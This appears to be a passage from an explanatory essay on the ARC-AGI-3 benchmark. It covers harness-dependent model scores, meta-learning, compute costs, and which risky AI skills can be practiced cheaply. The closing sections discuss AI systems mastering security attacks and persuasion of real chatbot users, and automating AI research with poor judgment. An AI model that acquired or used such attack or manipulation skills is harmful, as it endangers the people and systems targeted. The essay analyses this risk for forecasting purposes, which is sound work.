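An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels, which combine lessons from earlier ones, count for more. The foundation usually stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the median person, at which point it could score at most about 4%.

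This is close to the measurement that the critics of wasteful learners had wanted, and at first the results were on their side. In March the best of the large commercial models scored 0.5%. By July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best score the foundation had verified was 7.78%. The next two model generations changed the picture:

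| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

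The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps its reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI engineers had noticed this effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept solved all six levels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard one.

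The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, though skeptics can read the 100% as a score for the surrounding software. The 100% is the fairer number for a comparison with people because the setup preserves the model's memory, and a human tester also remembers the last move and the thinking behind it. The 70.3% is the better guide to how a model does when it can keep only its own notes.

### How expensive training can produce a quick learner

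A model that plays a new game well after a few dozen moves hasn't updated its parameters during the game. It keeps what it learns in the text and reasoning it carries from move to move. Its parameters came from earlier training and can hold general habits of investigation as well as facts about particular tasks.

A model might train on a thousand puzzles, each with a different hidden rule. Memorizing one puzzle's rule doesn't help with the next, so training on all of them favors methods that work on every puzzle, such as trying one action at a time, writing down what changed and dropping a guess that fails. This training is extremely inefficient per puzzle, but the resulting model may need very little experience to solve a new one. Researchers call this learning to learn, or meta-learning. It is the best reply to Lake and Chollet, because the inefficient training happens only once and the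 model can then learn many new puzzles quickly.

ARC Prize's description of GPT-6 Astra fits this account. The model wrote out the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes other models do something similar. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against the moves so far, corrects it and then uses it to plan. They report a score of 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, without changing the models' parameters.

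In effect, the agent writes its own simulator. The moves it tries there don't count as actions in the real game, just as AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move didn't count as moves on the board. Practicing in the simulator also makes the agent sample-efficient, since it needs little experience in the real game.

Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, found this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. This matters for the argument about practice because OpenAI credits a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the quick learning.

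*ARC-AGI-3* also gives a less flattering explanation for the two earlier tests in the series. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on them by the million, until the practice covers the type of puzzle so densely that the model needs little real adaptation. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes Google's Gemini 3 using the number code for the test's colors when nobody had mentioned the test or the code. To make this harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the new test's 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones, but a big enough collection of invented games might still overlap with them.

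In practice, the difference between a model that learns efficiently and one that has simply practiced a lot shows only when the model meets something far from all its training. Similarly, an observer can't tell someone who is brilliant at learning new card games from someone who has already played ten thousand of them until they both try a game without cards.

### What the games leave out

The test counts actions but not the thinking between them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 in computing. If that covered the 55-game set the foundation uses for commercial models, it comes to about $340 for each game, which a person should finish in about 20 minutes. The model learned from less experience than the human testers but cost far more.

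The games also stay still while the model thinks. No other person reacts to it, and most mistakes waste only a few actions. Each level has a definite win, and there are few possible actions. A new office job lasts longer than 20 minutes and has none of these features. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch a fourth test in early 2027, aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that call for new ideas.

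Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability to build such models is. He expects the best results where a program can check the answer, and trouble with open-ended tasks. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about ten tasks for AI. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them.

### Which risky skills agents can practice cheaply

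People who worry about dangerous AI care about some skills more than others. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a rule of thumb for sorting them. Current reasoning models can automate a field when they already have enough knowledge of it and when the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Adding the time one attempt takes gives this rough sorting:

| Skill | Where agents can practice | What checks the result | Time for one attempt |
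|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | The checker, exactly | Seconds to hours |
| Software | Isolated computer | Tests, with gaps | Minutes to hours |
| Security attacks | Isolated copy of the target | Whether the attack worked | Minutes to hours |
| Persuasion | Imitated people, or real ones | Replies and later behavior | Minutes to months |
| Laboratory work | Partial simulations, or a real laboratory | Measurements | Hours to weeks |
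| Long projects | Mostly the real world | Often a person's opinion | Weeks to months |

The published results broadly follow this order. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. The same OpenAI model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, and took about 40 minutes per task.

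Security results vary more than the table suggests. The software developer Simon Willison reports on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark ExploitBench but 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A clear signal of success makes practice possible, but attacks that almost never succeed at first give a learner almost nothing to reinforce, as with the deeper floors of Craftax.

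Persuasion is hard to practice in simulation. No simulator can predict how a given person will react to an argument, and a learner that practices on an imitation may only discover what persuades the imitation. But a company with a popular chatbot doesn't need a simulator to practice small acts of persuasion. It already has millions of conversations with real people running at once, and it can quickly see whether somebody keeps talking or buys something. Changing someone's political views over a year takes much longer to practice, and it is hard to tell afterward which conversation was responsible.

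Laboratory work can't be sped up this way. Cells grow at their own speed, and each parallel copy of an experiment needs its own equipment and materials. Simulations can model parts of the work, such as how a molecule folds, but they leave out problems like contaminated samples and badly labeled bottles.

For projects lasting months, simple arithmetic is discouraging. Beam's attempts averaged about 44 minutes and cost perhaps 28 cents each. An attempt that kept the hardware equally busy for 30 days would cost about $275, and a hundred million of them would cost $27 billion. Working out which of the early decisions mattered is hard as well. A reinforcement learner's horizon, roughly how far ahead it counts rewards, is

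H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time per step and γ is the weight that each step of delay puts on a future reward. With OpenAI Five's 0.133-second steps and a γ of 0.9993, H is about three minutes. Berner and colleagues found that a skilled policy improved when they lengthened its horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, or as many as 5,400 steps. That was encouraging, but a month is thousands of times longer than 12 minutes.

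Training on short tasks may still carry over to long ones, and there is little direct evidence on this. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes early testers' complaints about the model that had just scored 100% on the unfamiliar games, and one of its headings mentions a seven-day test that made no progress. A single complaint is weak evidence about long projects in general.

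### The worried reading and the skeptical one

On the worried reading, the order of the table is bad news because practice is easiest to provide for breaking into computers and writing software, and much of AI research consists of writing software. A system could become far better than people at these tasks while its judgment stays poor, which Mowshowitz calls a nightmare combination when AI companies are getting close to automating their own research. Better programmers also build better simulators, so other tasks could move up the table. And a model that learns unfamiliar games from a few dozen moves might need only a few real trials in a laboratory, which would remove much of the protection that slow experiments provide.

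The skeptical reading is that automation will come first where somebody expects to earn back the money, because collecting knowledge of a field and building reliable checks for it is expensive, as *ARC-AGI-3* points out. Success on checkable tasks is weak evidence about the rest, and the experience that would teach judgment is slow and hard to score. The paper's April 2026 version described highly efficient adaptation as still well out of reach for machines. Its own test was beaten within months, which is a reason to be cautious about that forecast, but the forecast concerned inventions that change a field, and a grid game with a hidden rule is a long way from that.

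The disagreement is about whether quick learning on tasks with clear scores transfers to tasks without them. If it does, the last three rows of the table are much less reassuring than they seem, because an agent would no longer need millions of attempts at persuasion or laboratory work to become good at them. The games can't settle this because every level has a clear win. Better evidence would come from repeated trials of work that lasts weeks, judged by experts who don't know which results came from an AI. The concern about security doesn't depend on that evidence, because agents can already practice security tasks millions of times with a usable score.
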